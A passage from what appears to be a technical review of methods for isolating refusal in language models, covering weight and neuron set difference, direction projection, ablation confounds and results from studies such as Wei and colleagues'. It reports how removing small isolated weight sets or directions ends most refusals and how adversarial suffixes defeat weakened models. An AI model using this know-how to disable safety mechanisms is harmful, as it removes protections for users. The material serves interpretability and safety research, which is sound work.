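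|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller Llama 2, top 1% | 0.63% | 37% | 0.23 |
| Larger Llama 2, top 1% | 0.66% | 34% | 0.20 |
| Smaller Llama 2, top 5% | 2.41% | 52% | 0.35 |
| Random sets, 1% | 0.99% | 1% | 0.005 |
| Random sets, 5% | 4.75% | 5% | 0.026 |

The overlap is about ten times the chance level at the 5% cut and 37 times at the 1% cut. So the weights that matter most for refusing are disproportionately ones the model also uses for other tasks, which fits the collapse in accuracy when these shared weights are not subtracted.

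The other half of the target set is harder to interpret. Importance scores are estimates from a sample (Wei and colleagues used 128 prompt-response pairs), and two samples of refusals would not give identical rankings. If two such samples shared only 60% of their top weights, a 52% overlap between refusals and general instructions would mean that the method barely distinguishes the two behaviours. If they shared 95%, most of the remainder would reflect a real difference. Splitting the refusal data in half and scoring each half would show how much two such samples share, and the 52% is difficult to interpret without that comparison.

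Other ways of scoring give very different overlaps. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) scored whole neurons in the attention layers by how much switching each one off shifts the model's output representation. They did this for 802 jailbreak prompts paired with refusals and for 1,000 ordinary prompts, and took the top 3% of neurons from each. In seven languages and three models with eight or nine billion weights, the two sets shared between 91% and 95% of their neurons. For English prompts in Llama 3.1, they shared 94.8%, which corresponds to a Jaccard index of about 0.90, so subtracting one set from the other leaves 0.16% of the neurons.

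The two studies differ in several ways, including the models and the size of the components. But much of the gap probably comes from the score, because a neuron that strongly shifts the representation on one kind of text will usually do so on another.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues take the high overlap as confirmation that subtraction filters out general language neurons. The overlap also makes the remaining set sensitive to the cutoff, because when two rankings agree this closely, many of the leftover neurons will be just above the cutoff on one list and just below it on the other. The leftover neurons are not just noise, since masking them raised the attack success rate far more than masking random neurons did. But most random neurons have little effect on anything, so a harder test would compare the leftover neurons with neurons that rank equally high on the refusal list but fall inside the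 reference set.

An overlap percentage is also misleading when the sets differ greatly in size. Orgad and colleagues found weights for refusal in Llama 3.1 with Wei and colleagues' method and again with their own signed scores, and describe the 0.02% overlap between the two sets as near zero. But the first set was about 2,600 times as large as the second. Even if the small set lay entirely inside the large one, the Jaccard index would be only 0.04%. If the 0.02% is a Jaccard index, the measure they use elsewhere, about half of the small set lies inside the large one. The share of the smaller set that lies in the larger is a better measure for sets of unequal size.

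### Subtracting scores instead of sets

In the ten-weight row, A has by far the highest score for refusal, but set difference discards it because it ranks third for general ability and the cut falls after the third weight. D stays, although its refusal score is half of A's and its general-ability score is almost the same (0.38 against 0.40). A hard cut ignores how far a weight is from the cutoff, so it treats A, which barely made the reference set, the same as B, which ranks first in it.

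An alternative is to subtract each weight's general score from its refusal score and rank the weights by the result. A then comes first with 0.50, followed by C with 0.40 and F with 0.21, while D gets 0.07. This ranking seems more intuitive, but the method works only if the two scores are on the same scale. SNIP scores for refusals estimate changes in the loss on refusals, and those for general instructions estimate changes in a different loss. If all the general scores were two and a half times as large, A would score 0.90 − 1.00 = −0.10 and fall below F. Set difference would give the same answer, since multiplying a whole list by a positive constant leaves its order unchanged.

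Comparing activations avoids the problem of scale, because both numbers come from the same neuron and are in the same units. *SEAL* (2026) subtracts each neuron's average activation on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones, and selects the neurons where the difference is unusually large in either direction, including those much more active on harmless prompts. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes a similar measure, the difference in how often a neuron activates on harmful and on benign queries. Neither measure tests whether the neuron affects the reply. A neuron that responds to the word "bomb" would score well even if its output had no effect on whether the model refused.

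Dividing one score by the other also deals with scale, since a constant factor no longer changes the order. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, ranked neurons by

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{importance for the ability to remove}}{\text{importance for the abilities to keep} + \epsilon},$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Their main target was the ability to write computer code, and they usually measured importance by a neuron's average absolute activation. The weakness of a ratio is that it can favour components that hardly matter to anything. In the ten-weight row, leaving out ε, F comes first with 6.25 and C second with 5. J comes third with 2.5, ahead of A with 2.25, though J has the lowest score on both lists.

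Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, combine ratios with ranks. Their aim is unlearning, which means making a model forget particular training data. For each weight they multiply its size by the ratio of its input's norm on the data to forget to the norm on the data to keep, giving a score *F*. Turning the ratio upside down gives a second score, *R*. They then rank the weights in each row by

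$$\text{rank}(F) - \beta\,\text{rank}(R) + \lambda\,\text{rank}(|W|).$$

The number β sets how strongly a weight is penalised for its importance to the data to keep. It plays a similar role to *p* in set difference, but lowers a weight's rank gradually instead of excluding it. The last term favours large weights, which counters the tendency of ratios to select trivial ones. In a test on a Llama 3.2 model with one billion weights, increasing β from 0 to 0.15 raised the general performance score from 0.38 to 0.49. However, the model could also reproduce more of the text it was supposed to forget, and its score for this rose from 0.055 to 0.099. With a graded penalty, researchers must therefore still choose between removing a behaviour thoroughly and preserving the model's other abilities.

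Chen, Hsieh and colleagues argue that nearly every weight has some importance for both behaviours, so weights should be compared by the ratio of the two rather than assigned to one behaviour or the other. Orgad and colleagues have evidence that importance declines gradually. They left the top-ranked weights for harmful responses in place and removed the same number from just below the cut. Harmfulness still fell, though consistently less than when they removed the top-ranked weights. The difference was modest in Llama 3.1 and pronounced in two Qwen models. The ranking is therefore informative, but the cut does not separate a distinct group of weights from the rest.

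Set difference finds the weights specific to a behaviour, which can be a small part of what the behaviour needs. The shared weights it discards may also be essential. In the ten-weight row, the two most important weights for refusal are both missing from the isolated set. Orgad and colleagues note that keeping only the weights they isolated and zeroing the rest makes the model collapse. *NeuroBreak* therefore calls the isolated set a list of priorities for intervention rather than a full account of the neurons that affect safety.

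Despite these losses, set difference is practical because it needs no common scale, has only two settings, and lets anyone check by hand why a weight is included or excluded. The graded methods keep more information, but their results depend on how much one behaviour counts against the other, which is set by the scaling of the scores or the value of β.

### Choosing p and q by the result

The definition does not specify *p* and *q*. Wei and colleagues tried values between 0.1 and 90 for each, measured each resulting model's refusal and general accuracy, and reported the pairs that gave the best combination. This is a reasonable way to show that a separating set exists, but it makes the reported numbers somewhat too good, because the best of many results tends to be partly due to chance.

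An attack success rate measured on 100 prompts has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. If twenty settings all had a true rate of 50% and their errors were independent, the best of them would score about 59% on average. The real inflation from picking the best setting should be smaller, since neighbouring settings remove many of the same weights and are tested on the same prompts. The changes in refusal that Wei and colleagues report are far too large to be due to luck. Selection matters more for claims about small differences, such as whether a removal lowers general accuracy by two points or five.

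Selection also affects the claim that the safety-critical part of the model is small. Wei and colleagues compared their methods only for removals below 3% of the weights, and they found sets that worked within that range. Their figure of about 3% is therefore a limit they set, and it does not measure how far refusal extends through the network.

*SEAL* raises a similar problem. It counts a neuron as safety-critical if its activation difference is more than two standard deviations above the average size, and describes these neurons as a sparse subset of about 3%. But if the differences were normally distributed noise, about 4.5% of neurons would pass that threshold, so the rule selects a small set whether or not safety is concentrated in a few neurons.

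Orgad and colleagues chose *p* and *q* on one set of prompts and tested them on another to guard against selection effects. They used 100 held-out AdvBench prompts for the choice and followed a rule fixed in advance, taking the setting with the best accuracy on trivia questions among those that brought the harmfulness score below 0.1. The final tests used HEx-PHI, a separate collection of harmful requests. For other harm-related abilities, such as explaining why a request is harmful, they reused the same *p* and *q* so that differences in the number of removed weights would not distort the comparison, even though a dedicated search found slightly better values. They caution that better settings may exist for some models, so differences between models are only modest evidence about how separable each one is.

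### Subtracting directions

Set difference can only keep or discard a whole component. If each neuron contributes to both behaviours, a finer operation may still separate the behaviours, because they may depend on different combinations of the same neurons. In their version for directions, Wei and colleagues use orthogonal projection, which splits a vector into the part along chosen directions and the part at right angles to them.

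They first collect a layer's outputs while the model processes the response tokens of refusals, and use a singular value decomposition to find the directions along which these outputs are largest. A matrix $P_s$ projects any output onto the top safety directions. The same calculation on general instructions gives $P_u$. With *W* as the layer's weight matrix and *I* as the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, the isolated part is

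$$\Delta W = (I - P_u)\,P_s\,W.$$

The factors apply from right to left. *W* computes the layer's output, $P_s$ keeps the part along the safety directions, and $I - P_u$ removes whatever in that part also lies along the utility directions. To ablate the isolated part, researchers replace *W* with $W - \Delta W$.

The number of safety directions, $k_s$, corresponds to *q*, and the number of utility directions, $k_u$, corresponds to *p*. Increasing $k_s$ widens the coverage, and increasing $k_u$ makes the filter stricter. If *W* has rank *R*, the isolated part has rank at most the smaller of $k_s$ and $R - k_u$.

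Suppose a layer has only two neurons, with outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$. Refusal depends on their sum, the safety direction (1, 1), and general ability depends on their difference, the utility direction (1, −1). Changing either neuron's output changes the sum and the difference by the same magnitude, so each neuron matters as much to refusal as to general ability. If the target set and the reference set use the same cutoff and break ties the same way, they contain the same neurons and their set difference is empty.

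For projection, the matrices are

$$P_s = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad P_u = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad I - P_u = P_s.$$

The isolated part is $P_s P_s W = P_s W$, which keeps the entire safety direction. If the layer's output is (3, 1), the part along the safety direction is (2, 2), and removing it leaves (1, −1). The sum falls from 4 to 0, while the difference stays at 2. Setting the first neuron to zero instead gives (0, 1), which damages both behaviours because the sum becomes 1 and the difference becomes −1.

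This case separates perfectly because the two directions are at right angles. In general, let *s* and *u* be vectors of length 1 along the safety and utility directions, with an angle *t* between them. Subtracting the utility part leaves

$$(I - P_u)\,s = s - (\cos t)\,u,$$

which has length sin *t*. At 90 degrees all of the safety direction survives, at 30 degrees half of its length does, and at 0 degrees nothing is left. The effect of an ablation shrinks faster than that, because what survives no longer points along the safety direction. Removing the isolated part reduces the layer's output along *s* by a share of only $\sin^2 t$.

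| Angle between safety and utility | Length that survives | Reduction in output along the safety direction |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1.00 | 100% |
| 60° | 0.87 | 75% |
| 30° | 0.50 | 25% |
| 10° | 0.17 | 3% |

Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so separating one from the other is easy. But utility takes up many directions. If researchers subtract 3,072 utility directions from a random safety direction, it keeps about half its length, and it keeps less if they subtract more.

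Wei and colleagues measure the overlap between two groups of directions by their subspace similarity. For groups of equal size, this is the average share of squared length that $P_u$ takes from the safety directions, and it corresponds to the 52% for weights. They compared 100 directions per behaviour, and random groups of that size would have a similarity of about 0.024.

Unlike set difference, projection guarantees that removing the isolated part leaves the layer's output along the chosen utility directions exactly unchanged for any given input, because $P_u(I - P_u) = 0$. But the guarantee covers only that layer and those directions. Later layers are nonlinear, so a change orthogonal to the utility directions can still affect general ability.

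The directions also depend on the size of the outputs, as in Wanda, and not on whether an output makes refusal more likely, so the top safety directions are largely general ones. When Wei and colleagues removed only the first direction without projecting out utility, benchmark accuracy fell to 0.38, about the level of guessing.

Projection suits networks in which individual neurons take part in several unrelated computations. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The drawback of projection is that a direction is not confined to particular weights, so removing one usually changes weights throughout the matrix. Wei and colleagues note that they could not easily freeze directions during fine-tuning the way they could freeze a set of weights.

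## The assumptions behind subtraction

Set difference nearly always leaves some components, whatever the two datasets contain. To conclude that these components are the part of the model specific to refusal, researchers rely on five premises:

1. The two calibration datasets differ only in the behaviour of interest.
2. The effects of components add up, so scores for single components predict what happens when researchers remove many at once.
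3. Each component has one function.
4. The reference data cover all of general ability.
5. If a behaviour fails when researchers remove a component, that component's function is to produce the behaviour.

None of these assumptions is strictly true of a language model, but some of the failures do little harm, and researchers can test for most of them.

### Datasets that differ in more than the behaviour

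Psychologists used subtraction long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Franciscus Donders (1818–1889) was the first to use it on thought, as Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen (2015) recount in *Donders is dead*. He compared how long people took to react to a signal with how long they took when they also had to choose a response, and attributed the extra time to choosing. Brain-imaging researchers later subtracted brain activity during a control task from activity during the task of interest.

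This inference depends on an assumption psychologists call pure insertion, which is that the task of interest adds one mental operation to the control task and leaves the others unchanged. *Mind the gap*, an article on creativity research, describes how easily this assumption can fail. Researchers have compared problems people solve in a flash of insight with problems they solve by analysis. But insight also involves getting stuck and then seeing the problem in a new way, so a difference between the scans has several possible causes.

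Even a single added operation can change how the others work. Friston and colleagues (1996), in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction*, looked for such changes with a factorial design, which varies two operations independently and measures all four combinations. Their two operations were recognising an object and retrieving its name. If *R* is the activity of a brain region, the interaction between the operations is

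$$(R_{\text{both}} - R_{\text{recognition}}) - (R_{\text{retrieval}} - R_{\text{neither}}).$$

Pure insertion assumes that the components of a task do not interact. Friston and colleagues found that retrieving names did not by itself activate the inferotemporal cortex, but strongly changed how that region responded during object recognition. A researcher who compared only retrieval with rest would have concluded that the region plays no part in retrieving names.

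Pure insertion seems to hold for some systems. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?* reports on a patient with a selective deficit in short-term memory for speech sounds, and concludes that subtraction works, at least in that domain.

For refusal, the usual datasets differ in many ways. The target data pair criminal requests with apologies, while the reference data pair everyday requests with helpful answers. A weight the model needs for words about weapons, or for ending a reply early, can therefore remain after the subtraction. Formatting can interfere too. Orgad and colleagues got substantially better results when they computed scores on plain text, without the markers that normally separate the user's turn from the model's. They suspect the markers add weights that process the format itself.

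An experiment with images shows how such a confound can mislead. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, searched for safety neurons in ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. To isolate the image's effect, they paired every image with the same neutral request for the steps of the activity shown. But the harmful images came from collections built for safety research, and the harmless ones from general photo collections. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the search found a single neuron. Silencing it cut refusals by 40 percentage points on held-out images from the same collections, but had no effect on images from other sources. Li and colleagues suggest that neurons like this one respond to surface features of the images used in the search.

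For text, they tried to avoid picking up topics such as weapons by labelling each request by how the model responded. They kept the harmful requests that the model refused and the harmless ones it answered, and discarded the rest. This does not separate topic from behaviour, because every refused request in the sample is harmful and every answered one is harmless. A factorial design would also need the discarded cases, in which the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. The next stage of their search tests whether each neuron affects refusal, which should eliminate neurons that only track the topic.

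Matched pairs are a better remedy. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, took harmful requests and reworded each one as little as possible to ensure that the model would refuse it. For each pair, they found the neurons whose activation rose most from the original to the reworded version, then kept only those that appeared for every pair. The two requests in a pair have the same topic and nearly the same wording. However, the rewording may also have made the harm more obvious, in which case some of these neurons could be involved in recognising harm rather than in refusing.

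Researchers can also subtract several reference sets. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a primer on brain imaging, says that using a variety of control conditions gives more confidence that a result is specific. In a study of refusal, the choice of reference sets determines which part of the behaviour the experiment isolates. Subtracting the set for innocent questions about dangerous topics would remove the components that handle the topic. Subtracting the set for polite refusals of impossible requests, such as one for next week's lottery numbers, would remove the components for declining and leave mostly those for recognising harm.

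### Components that can replace each other

Importance scores treat each component separately. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes three ways components can combine, named after logic gates. Suppose components A and B together produce a behaviour of strength 1. In an ADDER, each contributes half; in an AND, the behaviour requires both; and in an OR, either one is enough.

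| Arrangement | Loss without A | Loss without B | Sum of the two | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADDER | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Removing components one at a time gives scores that add up to the full effect only in the ADDER case. In the AND case, removing either component stops the behaviour, so each is credited with all of it. In the OR case, both components score zero because either one is enough to produce the behaviour, even though removing both would stop it. SNIP can also miss such a pair, because the loss can be flat around the current weights, as in the earlier toy network.

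An OR pair that serves refusal will not enter the target set, so the isolated set will be too small. An OR pair that serves general ability will not enter the reference set, and this omission can do more damage. If both components also matter to refusal, both end up in the isolated set, and removing them together destroys a general ability that neither component's score reflected.

Restoring components produces the opposite errors from removing them. If a model has lost both halves of an OR pair, restoring either half brings the behaviour back, so the experiment identifies both. If it has lost both halves of an AND pair, restoring only one does nothing. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) combines the two kinds of experiment to tell the three arrangements apart.

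When some components of a language model are ablated, others can make up part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. The standard example comes from GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and three attention heads help to write that name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 from an original 2.57 (on a logarithmic scale), because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

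Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement of that component in the intact model. They therefore measure each candidate's effect before and after removing the main components, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. This ranking places a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model. The method needs the main components as input, so for refusal it would depend on a good initial target set.

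Researchers have not settled what the compensating components do before the ablation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that earlier researchers found these components repeatedly, and that the most systematic study concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues argue that there is a single mechanism. In their account, the components are already active in the intact model, where they work against the behaviour.

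They studied how four models with seven to nine billion weights judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carry just over half of the effect. Instead of deleting these neurons, the team set their signal to a series of levels, λ. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it is the signal for the opposite answer. Between those limits, the contribution of a later component to the correct answer nearly followed a straight line:

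$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

Suppose a component has own = 1 and γ = −3. In the intact model its contribution is −2, so it works against the correct answer. When the main signal disappears, its contribution becomes +1, and it appears to have switched on as a backup even though own and γ have not changed. If a component did switch on only when the main signal failed, its contribution would instead stay flat and then rise. Of the 81 later components that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative.

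If this is right, importance scores can detect many backups in the intact model, but an absolute score will not distinguish them from components that support refusal. Ahmad and colleagues tested only components with a readable link to words for truth or falsity, so some dormant backups may also exist. On the GPT-2 names task, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the straight line, and all seven opposed the main signal.

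Li and colleagues dealt with self-repair by repeating their search. For each candidate neuron, they replaced its activation with its average on harmless requests and measured how far the probability of opening with a refusal fell. They kept the neurons whose effects stood out from those of 300 control neurons, then silenced all the neurons found so far and searched again. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they found 76, 22 and 7 neurons for refusing text requests over three rounds. Across the ten models, they found between 38% and 78% of the total in the first round.

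The number of neurons found does not always fall from one round to the next. In a version of Qwen3.5-9B that reasons before it answers, the three rounds found 50, 55 and 25, so a fourth might well have found more. Neurons found in later rounds may not all be backups. Li and colleagues test a fixed number of top-ranked candidates in each round, so setting aside the neurons already found lets them test others that might have passed in the first round. A second search after silencing random neurons would show how often this happens.

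The complete sets contain 48 to 130 neurons per model. On a separate collection of harmful requests, most of them accompanied by images, silencing these neurons cut refusals by 87 percentage points in one model but by only 8 in another. In some models, most refusals remain even after all the neurons found in three rounds are silenced.

### Components with several functions

The leading explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated things is superposition. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can represent each feature as one of these directions, spread across several neurons. The features interfere with one another, but this does little harm as long as few of them are active at once.

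Two neurons can represent three features, such as refusing, writing French and doing arithmetic, if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, later layers multiply each neuron's activation by the matching coordinate of the feature's direction, add the results and treat a negative total as zero. When only one feature is active, its readout is 1 and the other two readouts are 0.

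| Active feature | First neuron | Second neuron | Readout, both neurons | Readout without the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| French | −0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Arithmetic | −0.5 | −0.87 | 1 | 0.75 |

If each ranking keeps only its top neuron, the target set for refusing contains the first neuron and the reference set contains the second. Set difference then isolates the first neuron, which looks specific to refusal even though removing it also removes a quarter of the signal for French and for arithmetic. The method makes the separation look cleaner than it is here, whereas it found nothing to isolate in the earlier example, where two neurons mattered equally to both behaviours.

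Yan and colleagues found side effects of this sort, though they had not subtracted a reference set. When they set their refusal neurons to zero, the rate of harmful answers rose by an average of 13.26%, while zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 2.19%. Zeroing the refusal neurons also reduced accuracy in mathematics by 18.19%, compared with 7.32% for the random neurons. They take this as a sign that mathematical reasoning and safety are strongly entangled.

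A comparison with random neurons tends to exaggerate the entanglement, because the refusal neurons had large rises in activation and very active neurons probably matter more to every task. Random neurons of similar activity would be a fairer control. Orgad and colleagues built a control like this for weights. In each matrix, they removed as many random weights as in their original experiment, with nearly the same distribution of sizes but no weights in common. This did not reproduce the fall in harmful answers.

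Sometimes a behaviour is spread so widely that no single neuron has much effect. Li and colleagues searched Gemma-4-31B for neurons that respond to harmful images and found none, although the model refused more than 90% of the harmful images in the search data. Something in the network must produce those refusals, but a search through single neurons cannot find it.

Directions are the natural alternative to individual neurons, since a direction can span many neurons, as superposition requires. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Li and colleagues removed the 50 directions that best separate harmful images from harmless ones, and refusals fell by 53 percentage points. Removing 50 random directions lowered refusals by 25 points, so nearly half of the effect may come from general disruption.

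### Abilities missing from the reference data

Subtraction protects only the abilities that the reference data exercise. Let *S* be the target set, *R* the reference set and *M* the components that the model needs for abilities missing from the reference data. Then

$$(S \cap M) \setminus R \subseteq S \setminus R.$$

The isolated set on the right includes every component on the left. The components on the left serve both refusal and some ordinary ability, but they look specific to refusal because nobody measured that ability.

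The usual reference data probably lack some harmless tasks that are similar to refusal. Filtering safety-related examples out of Alpaca keeps refusals out of the reference set, but it may also remove tasks that use some of the same components, such as explaining to a student why fraud is illegal.

After removing weights for harmful answers, Orgad and colleagues found that their models refused more harmless questions about financial advice. They suggest that this topic is close to ones the models have learned to refuse, so disturbing the mechanism affects both. The same result would occur if the reference data contained too few financial questions to protect the weights the model needs to answer them. Researchers could test these explanations by adding financial questions to the reference data and repeating the subtraction. If the cause was a gap in the data, the extra refusals should disappear.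 If the behaviours share components, the refusals should persist, or the removal should become less effective against harmful answers.

Adding reference sets can shrink the target set by chance. If ten unrelated reference sets each contain 5% of a model's components, together they cover $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, of the model. Subtracting them would shrink any target set, even one unrelated to the reference abilities. Real reference sets overlap more than unrelated ones, so they cover less, but researchers still need to compare the shrinkage with what random sets of the same size would cause.

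Testing the ablated model on abilities that the reference data leave out is more practical, but such tests cannot cover everything a language model does. Weights are therefore specific to refusal only relative to a particular list of other abilities.

### What a loss after removal shows

A set of components is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour on its own. Ablation tests only for necessity, and Orgad and colleagues say they have not shown sufficiency. There can also be more than one necessary set. They found two sets of weights for refusal in Llama 3.1 that were very different in size but had similar effects on behaviour when removed, so finding one such set does not show that refusal happens only there.

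Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested lesion experiments on a device that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. Atari's game console ran on a nearly identical chip. The behaviours they studied were the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They disabled the chip's 3,510 transistors one at a time by forcing each to stay on, and counted a behaviour as lost if the system never drew the game's first frame.

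| Games lost | Transistors | Share of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| None | 1,565 | 45% |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

Set difference would isolate the 186 transistors that stopped only one game, with that game as the target and the other two as references. But these transistors are not specific to games, because they carry out simple operations, such as adding numbers, that any program can use. The chip came out in 1975, six years before *Donkey Kong*, so its designers cannot have built any part of it for that game. A transistor will stop only one game if that game's opening code happens to depend on an operation that the other two can start without. Jonas and Kording expect that the pattern would not generalise to other games.

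Some neuroscientists rejected the analogy between the chip and the brain. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski objects that brains, unlike the chip, have backup circuits and no software separate from their hardware. Language models are more like brains in both respects. But they resemble the chip in that a single set of weights performs many tasks, and the prompt determines which one, much as a game cartridge does. A component that performs some basic operation could therefore look like a refusal component because refusals use the operation and the reference tasks do not.

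Lesions can still locate a specialised part where one exists. In Brown's (2014) parable, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that those with only a display problem share damage to the video card. The video card does drive the display, although the finding does not explain how the card works.

How a neuron is removed can also cause a loss. Setting it to zero may give it a value it never takes in normal use, and the model may then fail because of that unusual value rather than because it lacks the neuron's information. This is why Li and colleagues used average values instead. Ahmad and colleagues add that neither zero nor the average reliably cancels a neuron's signal. The amount that remains varies by prompt.

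A double dissociation, in which two lesions each impair the behaviour that the other spares, is stronger evidence than a single dissociation. With only one lesion, the impaired behaviour may just be easier to disrupt. If any moderate damage stops a model from refusing but leaves its grammar intact, almost every removal will look specific to refusal. A second removal that damages grammar but spares refusal rules out that explanation. Orgad and colleagues report a double dissociation between refusing and producing harmful answers.

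Yet the microprocessor also shows a double dissociation, because removing some transistors stops only *Donkey Kong* and removing others stops only *Space Invaders*. A double dissociation establishes that two behaviours depend on different components, but not that either behaviour is its component's function. Jonas and Kording argue that they could learn much more from lesions if they could control exactly which code the chip was running. Researchers partly have this control with language models, because they choose the prompts. If a component's function is refusal, removing it should affect refusals in any wording and on any subject, but not unrelated tasks. If it merely performs a basic operation, a wide enough range of prompts should include a harmless task that fails without it.

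| Premise | How it can fail | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The datasets differ only in the behaviour | The topic, format or origin of the examples differs too | Use matched pairs, several references, or all four combinations of topic and behaviour |
| Effects add up | Backups score zero, while components that work only together each get full credit | Search again after the removal, and restore components as well as removing them |
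| Each component has one function | One neuron carries parts of several features, or one behaviour is spread over many neurons | Try directions, and compare with random components of similar size and activity |
| The reference data cover general ability | Components for a missing ability look specific to the target | Test abilities outside the reference data, add those that suffer and repeat |
| A loss after removal reveals function | The component performs a basic operation that the behaviour happens to use | Look for a double dissociation, then test new prompts and unrelated tasks |

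## Isolating refusal: results and repeatability

When Wei and colleagues removed the whole target set for refusal from the smaller Llama 2 model, its accuracy fell from 0.58 to chance. Removing an isolated set of less than 3% of the weights also ended most refusals but left accuracy above 0.5. Results were similar for the larger model, which has 13 billion weights. The difference in accuracy between the two removals is the main evidence that refusal is at least partly separable from general ability.

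Removing the whole target set did more damage even though the set was smaller, at no more than 1% of the weights. Subtracting a reference set of equal size from the top 1% leaves 0.63% of the weights, and the model still scored 0.54 with those removed. The collapse must therefore have come mostly from removing the shared weights, which are only 0.37% of the model. Removing a handful of them may have been enough, since Orgad and colleagues cite later work in which removing individual "super weights" wrecked a model's general abilities.

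Wei and colleagues suggest that removing shared weights impairs the model's ability to write grammatical sentences. We therefore learn little about refusal itself from the refusals that disappeared when those weights were removed.

### How mild the damage was

Wei and colleagues say that removing the isolated set has a mild effect on general ability. The score falls from 0.58 to 0.51, but guessing alone would score about 0.375, so the model loses 0.07 of its 0.205 above chance, or 34%. The last column of the table applies the same calculation to other removals from the smaller model.

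| Weights removed | Harmful requests not refused | Accuracy | Above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.58 | 0% |
| Isolated set, 0.63% | 10% | 0.54 | 20% |
| Isolated set, 0.86% | 6% | 0.58 | 0% |
| Isolated set, 2.10% | 70% | 0.53 | 24% |
| Isolated set, 2.41% | 92% | 0.51 | 34% |
| Whole target set, at most 1% | Nearly all | 0.35 | All |

The average may also hide a larger loss on one benchmark. A fall of 0.07 in the average of six benchmarks is a total fall of 0.42. One yes-or-no benchmark could account for 0.30 of that by dropping from 0.80 to 0.50, the score expected from guessing, while the other five fell by only about 0.02 each.

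In the larger model, accuracy was 0.60 after small removals and 0.54 after a removal that eliminated 96% of refusals. If the intact model scores close to 0.60, that removal reduced accuracy above chance by about 27%.

The loss of a quarter to a third of measured ability is substantial, but much smaller than the almost complete loss of refusal, so refusal and measured ability can't depend on exactly the same weights. Some of the isolated weights evidently also help with reading comprehension or school science, so the results do not support the claim that these weights contribute only to safety.

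Refusal also weakened gradually. When Wei and colleagues removed less than 1% of the larger model's weights, it still refused 70% to 87% of plain harmful requests. When the requests included adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text optimised to defeat refusals, the ablated model refused only 8% to 18%, while the intact model refused all of them. Plain requests probably trigger refusal by a wide margin in the intact model, so it can lose some of the responsible weights and still refuse. A test with plain requests alone would miss most of this damage.

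Subtracting directions instead of weights worked better in the smaller model. Removing isolated directions ended about 70% of refusals and left accuracy between 0.57 and 0.59, with no clear loss of general ability. Removing isolated weights had a similar effect on refusal but lowered accuracy to 0.53. In the larger model, weights worked better. Removing them ended 96% of refusals and left accuracy at 0.54, while removing directions ended 91% and left it at 0.52. Superposition would favour directions, but conflicting results from two models are only a weak test of this.

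### Attention heads and layers

Wei and colleagues also used probes to choose which attention heads to remove. Each probe was a simple classifier that predicted from one head's output whether an instruction was harmful or harmless. They trained a probe for each of the smaller model's 1,024 heads, ranked the heads by their probes' accuracy on held-out instructions, and removed between 10 and 300 of the top heads. At any given level of general accuracy, this ended fewer refusals than removing isolated weights did.

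The probes were a poor basis for ranking the heads. About half of them had an accuracy above 0.95, and the worst reached 0.78. With 240 held-out instructions, an accuracy of 0.95 has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the order among the top 500 heads must have been largely luck. A high score also shows only that a head's output contains information about the request, which the model may not use when it refuses. The harmful and harmless instructions were about different subjects, so any head whose output encoded the subject of a request would have scored well.

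This comparison changed several things at once. Each head contains many weights, and Wei and colleagues did not exclude the heads that matter for general ability from the set they removed. Either difference could explain why removing heads did worse, even if the probes had ranked the heads perfectly.

They also compared how much the target and reference sets overlap in different layers. With both sets cut at 5%, the overlap was lower in MLP layers than in attention layers, and the same was true of directions. They conclude that MLP layers separate the two behaviours better. But noise could also lower the overlap, because if importance scores vary more between samples of prompts in MLP layers than in attention layers, the two sets will share fewer MLP weights even if the behaviours are equally entangled in both. Comparing two samples of refusals, layer by layer, would show whether noise is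 the cause.

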